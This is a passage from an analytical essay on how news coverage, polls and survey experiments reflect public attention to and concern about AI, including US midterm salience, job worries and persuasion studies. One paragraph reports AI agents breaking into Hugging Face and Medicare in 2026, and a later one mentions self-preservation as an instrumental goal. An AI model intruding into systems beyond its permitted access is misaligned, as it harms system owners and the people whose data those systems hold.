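Downs based his cycle on impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by treating changes to US federal agencies as a sign of political attention. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than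 before, which supports Downs's claim that attention to an issue doesn't fall all the way back to its earlier level. The comparison is rough, because for areas that peaked in the 1940s, the only earlier years in the data are 1933 to 1939. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, had no more activity after its peak than before.

Public concern about the environment, Downs's own example, also faded less than "boredom" suggests. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reviews a decade of polls and finds that pollution had largely disappeared from Americans' lists of the biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had lasted.

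### What the coverage of AI contains

AI gets plenty of news coverage. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, describes a surge in recent years, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites five studies that found a sharp increase.

Much of the earlier coverage of AI followed the companies' own timetable. In 2018, nearly 60% of British articles about AI focused on the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that 86% of articles in three German newspapers between 2016 and 2021 presented AI positively.

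Leading newspapers have since become more critical. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023, which found more criticism than complaints about hype would suggest. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which covers 12,924 articles from 12 sources, finds that North American stories lean towards caution. Business coverage seems more positive. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classes 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive and 32% as neutral. Such articles tend to start from firms that have adopted AI, and the institute recommends giving more space to those that have not.

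*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) bears most directly on Karnofsky's complaint. It found that three prominent American dailies took a cautious tone and emphasized everyday uses and present effects more than speculative futures. People tired of hype will see this as good journalism. Karnofsky would see it as the problem, since the future he wants people to think about is speculative. Both reactions are reasonable, because a reporter can check what a hospital's software did last month but can't check a claim about 2060.

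Cautious coverage can also leave companies' claims untested. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers. In SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the researcher Felix Simon says journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value, and the journalism professor Marisa Porto adds that they rarely go back to find out whether a product worked. Without follow-up reporting, readers learn what each model was supposed to do but can't tell whether AI is progressing quickly or just being advertised well.

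Product launches also influence when people talk about AI and who joins in. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws public attention to an issue. They analysed 3.8 million tweets from 1.6 million users over the next two months. People with technical skills such as programming tended to join the conversation early and to be positive, while people whose work centres on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The conversation became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, as early enthusiasts mostly kept their views.

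Twitter users are not typical of the public, and two months is a short period. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a change in people's opinions from a change in their tone, a mistake that would be just as easy to make with newspapers. The launch also made progress look more sudden than it was. OpenAI had published GPT-3, the language model behind ChatGPT, in 2020, so most people noticed several years of development within a single week.

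### When the warnings were the news

Some of the daily news in 2026 was about AI. AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare, an OpenAI executive answered questions at a parliamentary hearing, California sued, and the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. After such a year, it is hard to argue that everyday news keeps AI out of view. Some officials even learned of incidents from the press.

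It is more doubtful that readers could see a trend in these stories. News reports appear when somebody discloses an event, which may be long after it happened. The Medicare intrusion took place in June but became public only after the July attack on Hugging Face, so readers learned of the two in reverse order. The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard companies look for them. To judge whether agents were becoming more dangerous, a reader would need to know how many were running and how often they misbehaved, which a report of one break-in can't show.

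Coverage of individual events can exaggerate a trend as well as hide it. Galtung and Ruge argued that once a subject has made the headlines, it stays in the news for a while even if later events are much smaller. After the Hugging Face incident, an intrusion that editors would have ignored in the spring could make the front page. Readers might then think that incidents had become more frequent when only the threshold for reporting them had fallen.

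Some people see little of this coverage. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2025, about 40% of people across dozens of countries said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. A year of headlines therefore reaches fewer people than a journalist might assume. But the survey question covered news in general, and someone who skips reports about wars may still read about chatbots.

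### Who reports the trend?

Galtung and Ruge expected slower publications, from weeklies to yearbooks, to cover some of what daily newspapers miss. For AI, these include METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the annual International AI Safety Report. But AI changes too slowly for a daily paper to capture and too fast for a yearbook, so monthly or quarterly figures would suit it better.

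Publishing figures doesn't ensure that the public sees them. One way to get a trend into the news is to turn it into events, as a government does when it inaugurates a dam. A new record on a well-known test, for example, is easy to report. But this can make steady change look sudden, as with the frozen lakes. Charting the new record beside all the earlier ones would reduce that problem, and the popularity of some graphics on social media suggests that people would look at the chart.

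Forecasters can provide estimates of what comes next, which newspapers and test results don't contain, but their record is mixed. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's test scores in 2022, so a newspaper that accurately reported their median forecasts would have made its readers complacent.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* reports that many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused harm or nearly done so, come from newspaper articles. Any trends researchers find in the database therefore reflect what news editors choose to cover. A harm that builds up slowly, or that no company has disclosed, is likely to be missing from both the news and the database.

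## How worried is the public about AI, and how much does it weigh in their choices?

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans had noticed the news about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed reports that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, so the real share is probably lower. Even so, Karnofsky's 2021 complaint that hardly anyone was paying attention no longer holds for the United States.

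Surveys can also help us understand the later steps of taking AI seriously, but only if we distinguish concern from salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when surveyed about AI. Salience is how much weight they give AI relative to all other issues, for example when they vote. In 2026, Americans' concern about AI was high, but its salience was much lower.

### How many people are worried

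In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Slowing down AI development was a good thing to 55% and a bad thing to 13%. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

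Public opinion is similar in other Western countries. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) for Politico on 13–15 September. In each country, 45% to 51% thought AI was already advanced enough and that developers should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted them to continue for the benefits (Irtafax, 2026). Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would wipe out humanity.

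In May 2026, King's College London found that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects, and 57% expected it to cause widespread unemployment (ITPro, *British public deeply fearful of AI*). Half thought the effects would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest. University students were more likely than the public to think AI was positive for humanity (43% compared with 24%). In the American poll by AP-NORC, however, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

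These figures all come from rich Western countries, and attitudes elsewhere can be very different. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 25 countries in 2025. About half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% of South Koreans.

So far, most Americans say they don't want their country to win an AI race, though Karnofsky expected many people who came to care about AI to want this. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the United States, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly under half thought competing with China was highly important. Donald Trump's supporters are more divided. Public First found that 44% of his 2024 voters supported a pause and 40% opposed one, and almost half thought the country should keep its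 lead even if that meant taking risks. A president who listens mainly to his own voters will therefore hear considerable support for racing.

### What the wording does to the answer

Polls can give quite different results on what looks like the same opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% said a positive one, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. Another Ipsos poll, for ABC News and The Washington Post, found that 57% thought AI was bad for society. The 18-point gap is probably due more to differences in the questions than to people changing their minds. Many people seem to have no firm view, and whether they pick a side depends on how easy it is to say "not sure".

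The same goes for slowing down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than four times as many people said a slowdown would be good as said it would be bad. Public First posed a harder choice by describing what people would give up if AI development paused, and the lead for pausing was much smaller in all six countries. Pausing is also more drastic than slowing down, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from mentioning what people would give up. Choosing between developing AI "safely and responsibly" and staying ahead is easier than either, since hardly anybody favours irresponsible development.

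Answers about extinction need the most caution. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. Across Public First's six countries, an average of 12% agreed that humanity would "almost certainly" be destroyed. If one adult in eight firmly believed this, we would expect to see it in how they save, vote and plan for their children. Some surely mean it, but others are probably choosing the most alarming option to express dislike of AI or distrust of the people who make it.

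People can also be highly concerned about AI without believing that it is powerful. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, 80% were at least somewhat concerned about AI, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. But 76% were also sceptical of its accuracy, and 64% thought it was harmful for education. A parent who worries that a chatbot does a child's homework badly counts as concerned, but may not believe that AI could change the world. The answers about jobs are better evidence of that belief.

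### Has worry grown?

Asking the same question repeatedly avoids most of the wording problem, because the wording can skew the answers in the same way each time. WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* reports two such series from Pew, and Gallup has the longest.

| Question (United States) | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% in 2021 | 52% |
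| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64% in 2024 | 71% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in 2025 | 55% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| Worried that technology will soon make their own job obsolete (Gallup, workers only) | 13% in 2017, 20% in 2025 | 27% |

The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series is no bigger than the poll's margin of error, so it may be chance. The rises in the other series are too big for that, but they did not all happen at the same time. Pew had already recorded 52% in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, so general unease jumped early and has hardly moved since. Expectations about jobs and personal harm have kept rising. Pew's figure may have barely changed because the question asks people to weigh concern against excitement,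 and both may have grown.

Americans have become more worried about AI even as more of them use it. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who said they use AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share who expect AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points. Only 27% said they had never used AI. This counts against the idea that people fear AI only because they have never tried it, but it doesn't show that using AI makes people worry, because the new users and the newly worried could be different people.

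### What voters did with their worry

A few weeks before the US congressional midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). It was very important to 44% of voters, compared with 84% for the economy, 73% for the future of democracy and 68% for healthcare.

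AI ranked eleventh, ahead of climate and environmental policy, which came thirteenth with 41%, even though climate change has had decades of campaigns, treaties and scientific reports and AI has been a subject of mass politics for about four years. The parties were also less divided on AI. Climate policy was very important to 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican ones, while AI was very important to 54% and 34%, a gap less than half as wide.

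Pollsters got very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters, depending on what else respondents had to consider:

| What the pollster asked in autumn 2026 | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Would you be more likely to vote for a candidate who favours stricter guardrails? (Quinnipiac) | AI | Nearly three quarters |
| Is it very important to your vote? (Pew) | AI | 44% |
| Was it crucial or a major factor in your vote? (exit polls) | AI data centres | 56% |
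| What is the most important issue facing the country? (NBC News) | AI data centres | 3% |

Quinnipiac asked people to judge an imaginary candidate on AI alone, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Real candidates also have a party, a record and a position on taxes, so a voter can sincerely prefer AI guardrails without ever choosing a candidate because of them.

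In the exit polls, which are surveys of people who have just voted, 23% considered AI data centres (the buildings full of computers that run AI) crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor. Voters could call as many issues important as they liked, which may help explain such high shares for an issue that few people had heard of two years earlier. According to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten cited the cost of living, and about as many cited corruption. When voters had to choose one issue, the economy came first and democracy second.

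Before the vote, sceptics cited NBC's 3% as proof that the media had invented the "data centre election". Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) answered that 3% was a lot more than in 2024, when nobody would have named the issue. It also argued that the figure leaves out voters who listed the cost of living but blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Both sides can be right, because most voters can care somewhat about an issue that very few rank first.

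An issue that a majority considers a major factor can hurt a candidate who takes an unpopular position on it. But getting an overloaded legislature to spend months on a difficult law usually takes people who put the issue first, and few people put AI first. The polls are consistent with a public that would punish a politician for openly ignoring AI's dangers but would not notice if an AI bill died in committee.

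People who are very worried about AI may still vote on other issues, because an issue can only decide someone's vote if the candidates differ on it. Few Americans see much difference between the parties on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, about four in ten trusted neither party to handle it, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own was better on AI. If one party took a clear position on AI, the issue could quickly matter more in elections without anyone becoming more worried.

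### Data centres are a different issue

The exit polls and NBC asked about AI data centres, which people can oppose without having any view about advanced AI. In August 2026, researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults and asked them to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry behind it.

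These answers also weaken Reason's argument that higher electricity prices are voters' main concern about data centres, since almost three times as many people in this survey mentioned the environment. However, people answering open questions mention whatever comes to mind first and may leave out reasons they would have ticked on a list.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters' views of data centres were connected to their views of AI. The August survey found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. That is consistent with the issue winning votes, but a survey taken at one moment can't rule out that people adopted the position of a party they already preferred. It is also unclear whether the issue helped candidates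 who campaigned on it. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because their Republican opponents had also turned against data centres.

Pew's 44% is the better figure for judging whether people take transformative AI seriously, because it is about AI alone. It is still an upper estimate, since a voter could call AI very important because of deepfakes, schools or jobs without ever having thought about machines that do the work of scientists.

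Unlike transformative AI, a data centre stands in a particular town, makes noise, and needs a council vote by a certain date, and voters can stop it. This contrast suggests that people rank a problem highly when it is close to home and they can do something about it, not simply when they think it is grave. Only 8% of registered voters told Pew that they like leaders who support building data centres nearby, so opposing construction is an easy way for local politicians to please voters. Nobody has found an equally easy way for politicians to show they are dealing with the loss of human control over AI.

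### Fewer jobs, but not mine

Most people expect AI to eliminate jobs, but most workers aren't especially worried about their own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, while 69% of workers were not especially worried about theirs. SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* describes a similar result from a Fox News poll, in which 59% of registered voters believed AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over five years, but 69% of employed voters were unconcerned about their own jobs.

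The two answers seem contradictory, but both can be correct. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and up to nine in ten workers could also be right in expecting to keep theirs. Psychologists have another explanation for the difference, which is that people commonly think accidents, illness and divorce are less likely to happen to them than to others.

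Workers as a group do not look complacent. Gallup found early in 2026 that 18% of American employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years. If all of them were right, nearly one job in five would disappear by 2031. Losses would have to be much larger than that for the other 82% to be wrong, as a group, to stay calm. The workers at risk may still be among those who are calm, but polls cannot show whether they are.

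People may also know more about their own work than about the economy. An electrician knows which parts of the job a chatbot can't do, but relies on the news to judge other people's jobs. This may not fully explain the gap, because it implies that people who have seen AI at work should be the calmest, and Gallup found that the share expecting to lose their jobs rose to 23% in organisations that had adopted AI. The difference is small, though, and these organisations may have more of the office jobs that AI can do. *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won't use it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about half of American employees used AI once a year or less, so many have had little chance to learn what it can do in their jobs. Scott Segal, a 53-year-old social worker in Virginia, regularly uses AI to find services for his patients. He thinks it could soon replace him and says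 he is planning ahead.

The gap between people's worry about AI's effect on society and their worry about its effect on themselves has begun to narrow. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup conducted the survey between 3 and 24 August (dpa-AFX, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*). Worry about layoffs, shorter hours and lower pay was largely stable over the year, so the rise is unlikely to reflect only growing gloom about the economy. It is the best sign in any of these polls that concern about AI is becoming personal. The question covered technology in general, not AI specifically, but no other technology is an obvious cause of such a sudden rise.

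College graduates used to feel safer than other workers. Only 8% of them were worried in 2021, but this rose to 20% by 2023 and 25% in 2026, close to the 29% among workers without degrees. Age now matters more than education, with 34% of workers under 45 worried, compared with 19% of older workers. Some older workers are probably less worried because they expect to retire before AI takes over their jobs.

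Worry may grow further if people see colleagues lose their jobs, which few have so far. The American unemployment rate was a steady 4.1% when Gallup published its results, although there were signs of weaker hiring for junior workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Workers who see everyone around them still employed have reasonable evidence about the present, but whether it is good evidence about 2030 depends on how fast AI spreads through workplaces. They have more reason to be calm if Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption is right than if MacAskill and Moorhouse's account is.

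### When people expect the change

Researchers rarely ask the public when, rather than whether, AI will change things. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey that asked both. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, how soon, with options from less than a year to more than 20 years.

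| Development | Share who expect it |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% |

In 2024, Swedes tended to expect the medical advances within 6 to 10 years, but machines that match humans at every job only after more than 20 years, if ever. Fors Connolly and colleagues contrast this with the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median prediction for human-level AI was 2031 when they wrote. The forecasters could be wrong, and they use a different definition. But if they are roughly right, most Swedes expected the most important change more than a decade too late or not at all.

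The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. More people expected superintelligent machines that nobody can control than expected machines that can do every job as well as a person, even though superintelligence seems the greater achievement. A likely explanation is that many people answered each question separately, according to how plausible or familiar it sounded, rather than from a single picture of the future. Someone could still hold both views consistently, for example by thinking that a machine could outwit every government but never be a good nurse.

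American polls about jobs suggest that people don't have firm dates in mind either. In the Fox poll, 59% expected more jobs to disappear than appear over the next five years. In a study by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, and in a Pew survey, 71% expected fewer over the next twenty. If people were picturing a gradual decline, the share should keep rising as the period gets longer, but it was lower for twenty years than for ten. The polls' different wording and samples could explain this, and some people may expect employment to fall and then recover. But the same pattern would appear if most people had a general sense that AI is bad for jobs and gave much the same answer whatever the period.

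Expected timing may help explain why concern about AI counts for so little at elections. Members of the House of Representatives serve two-year terms, so a voter who is struggling to pay the rent and thinks human-level AI is more than 20 years away can reasonably vote on the rent. Telling that voter that AI is dangerous would add little to what most people already say they believe, but evidence that human-level AI could arrive within a few years might change how they rank the issue. Even then, the earlier date would matter only if the voter also thought that somebody on the ballot could do something about AI.

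## Do warnings, arguments and forecasts change minds?

Telling people that AI could soon do most jobs does little to change what they want from their government. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in a survey experiment in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. The groups were random, so differences in their answers could be traced to what they had read. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no date.

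Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the groups that read a forecast, taken together, were more worried about unemployment caused by technology than the control group. But they were no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or public money for retraining. Earlier dates generally did not cause more worry than later ones, and only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself.

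Menon and Zhang suspect that 2060 sounded more credible than earlier dates. They did not test whether people believed the forecasts, but their guess is reasonable, because anyone who read in March 2024 that AI would be ready to replace nurses within two years had good reason to doubt it. If Menon and Zhang are right, campaigners who quote the earliest date they can find may be failing to persuade the readers they most want to reach.

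The difference between the dates may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the 2060 text raised worry by 5 points and the 2026 text by 4, each with a margin of error of 4.5. Only the 2060 text's effect would be statistically significant, although the two effects were nearly the same size. The safest reading is that the date made little difference.

A bigger limitation is that the forecasts hardly changed participants' own estimates of when jobs would disappear. A short text citing experts was not enough to make them expect human-level AI within a few years, so the experiment can't show what people would want if they did expect it.

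### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about AI have a harmful effect. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords has called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that much of the criticism appears in the popular media, from scholars such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The critics' main concern is that speculation about extinction uses up limited attention, which suits technology companies whose products are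 already doing harm.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this idea on 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

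The extinction headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not reduce concern about present harms. In February, people who read them rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms than the control group did. The increase in June was smaller and could be due to chance. These readers still thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

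One result points the other way. In May, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four would probably pass the usual threshold by luck even if all 69 were false. The larger June study found no such fall, so the May result may well have been a fluke.

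This is good evidence about private worry, but it doesn't settle the whole dispute. Participants rated each danger separately and could give high marks to all of them, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited sitting days. Eisensee and Strömberg's study of disaster relief showed that victims can miss out on American help when other news competes for attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false, but accepts that focus can be limited, especially in politics. To test the critics' claim about policymakers, a researcher would have to find out whether officials who hear more about extinction spend less time and money on present harms.

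Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### What an argument does to a probability

Arguments give reasons to believe in a danger that headlines mostly just assert. Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research group best known for its surveys of AI experts, tested some arguments on about 570 Americans. They asked each person how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power, showed them one argument, and then asked again. Grace described the results in September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

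AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that people will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, so AI will end up controlling the future. One counterargument it lists to this is that AI may not tend to have bad goals.

In the first round, 40 participants saw the argument along with counterarguments. Of these, 21 lowered their probability estimates and 7 raised them, though many of those who lowered theirs still called the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments and polled 500 people. In this group, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. Forty people are too few to rely on, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the two versions. But in a real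 debate someone usually raises the counterarguments, so the first round may be closer to what a campaign would face.

Grace and Young also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but only two genuine arguments did worse at raising participants' probabilities.

The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use all the time, performed worst. It gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, but participants' own estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. One reader of the results suggested that the 5% figure, though alarming to a policymaker, may have reassured participants who had already given a higher number.

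Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy", and some of the changes in people's answers were clearly noise. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose from a list of ranges gave much lower probabilities from the start. Many people do not seem to hold a definite probability that an argument could raise or lower.

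A live event allows much more time for persuasion. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

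| Answers of 89 attendees | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the probability at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The change in the median makes the shift in people's answers look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

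Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who considered themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the objections, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing are better able to understand human values, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

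The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results, and those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. Everyone who did so answered immediately after the talk, there was no control group, and Soares was helping to evaluate his own talk. A less interested audience might not change its answers as much, although self-selection does not explain why people in this one changed theirs during the evening.

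People report bigger changes when researchers ask them directly whether they changed their minds than when researchers compare their answers from before and after. In a small pilot that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 79% said three minutes of material made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they became more supportive of federal AI regulation. At Harvard, only a third of the audience gave a higher estimate after an hour than before. Someone who has just read a text meant to worry them can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Before-and-after questions are more trustworthy, but they can have the same problem.

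*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists and found that those least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as preserving themselves. Field concludes that good communication about AI safety should start by explaining such concepts.

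The cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Some respondents were safety researchers, who need to know these terms for their work. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part. In the Harvard survey, attendees who already knew the subject well started with much the same estimates as newcomers, which is another reason for doubt.

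### What people want politicians to do

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for separating belief from action. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Some participants read an invented politician's statement predicting that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promising to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement that promised to promote the technology, or a balanced one that promised both, and a control group read nothing. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, which made sure they read it, but few real speeches get such close attention.

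In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement moved optimists most, and the optimistic one moved pessimists, so the statements brought people's views closer together. Battiston and colleagues think this convergence helps explain why parties have avoided the subject, since a party gains little from an issue that does not divide voters.

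It is less clear that the statements made people favor specific policies. Reading any of them, even the optimistic one, increased support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts, so part of the effect may come simply from thinking about AI for a few minutes. The clearest exception was a tax on robots, which was more popular with people who read the pessimistic statement than with those who read the optimistic one.

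This makes the result easier to reconcile with Menon and Zhang's finding that policy views did not change. They asked about particular remedies, such as a basic income. The 6.7-point rise came from a yes-or-no question about whether politicians should intervene, which people can answer without thinking about what the intervention would cost. Warnings seem better at persuading people that politicians should act than at winning support for a particular law.

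When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or in which policies they preferred. With roughly 750 people in each group, this follow-up would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect, but could have missed one half that size. The effect of a single warning may therefore fade within about two months, although we can infer little from this about repeated warnings.

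### The gap between saying and signing

Battiston and colleagues also asked participants whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. Almost 43% said yes. At the end of the survey, they could follow a link to the petition they had chosen. About 3% of the sample signed, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

Inconvenience probably explains some of the gap. The researchers wanted to show the link straight after the question, but the polling company did not allow it, so people had to finish the survey, visit another website and sign a public petition. Battiston and colleagues point out that the same rate across the American population would still produce 6.8 million signatures. But every American would have to see the petition, and this survey paid people to read its material, which a real campaign cannot do.

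The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement convinced more people that politicians should act, but it had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore true of the optimistic and balanced statements but not of the pessimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether the pessimistic statement affected how many people actually signed.

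Worried people may have been more likely to sign after saying they would. In the control group, about a quarter of those willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12% of the actual signatures. The balanced petition got 52% and the pessimistic one 36%. The comparison is rough because the signatures came from all groups, not just the control group.

The experiments measured different things, and some had better comparisons than others:

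| What the researchers measured | What people read or heard | Change | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about unemployment from technology | A forecast with a date (Menon and Zhang) | Modest rise | Yes |
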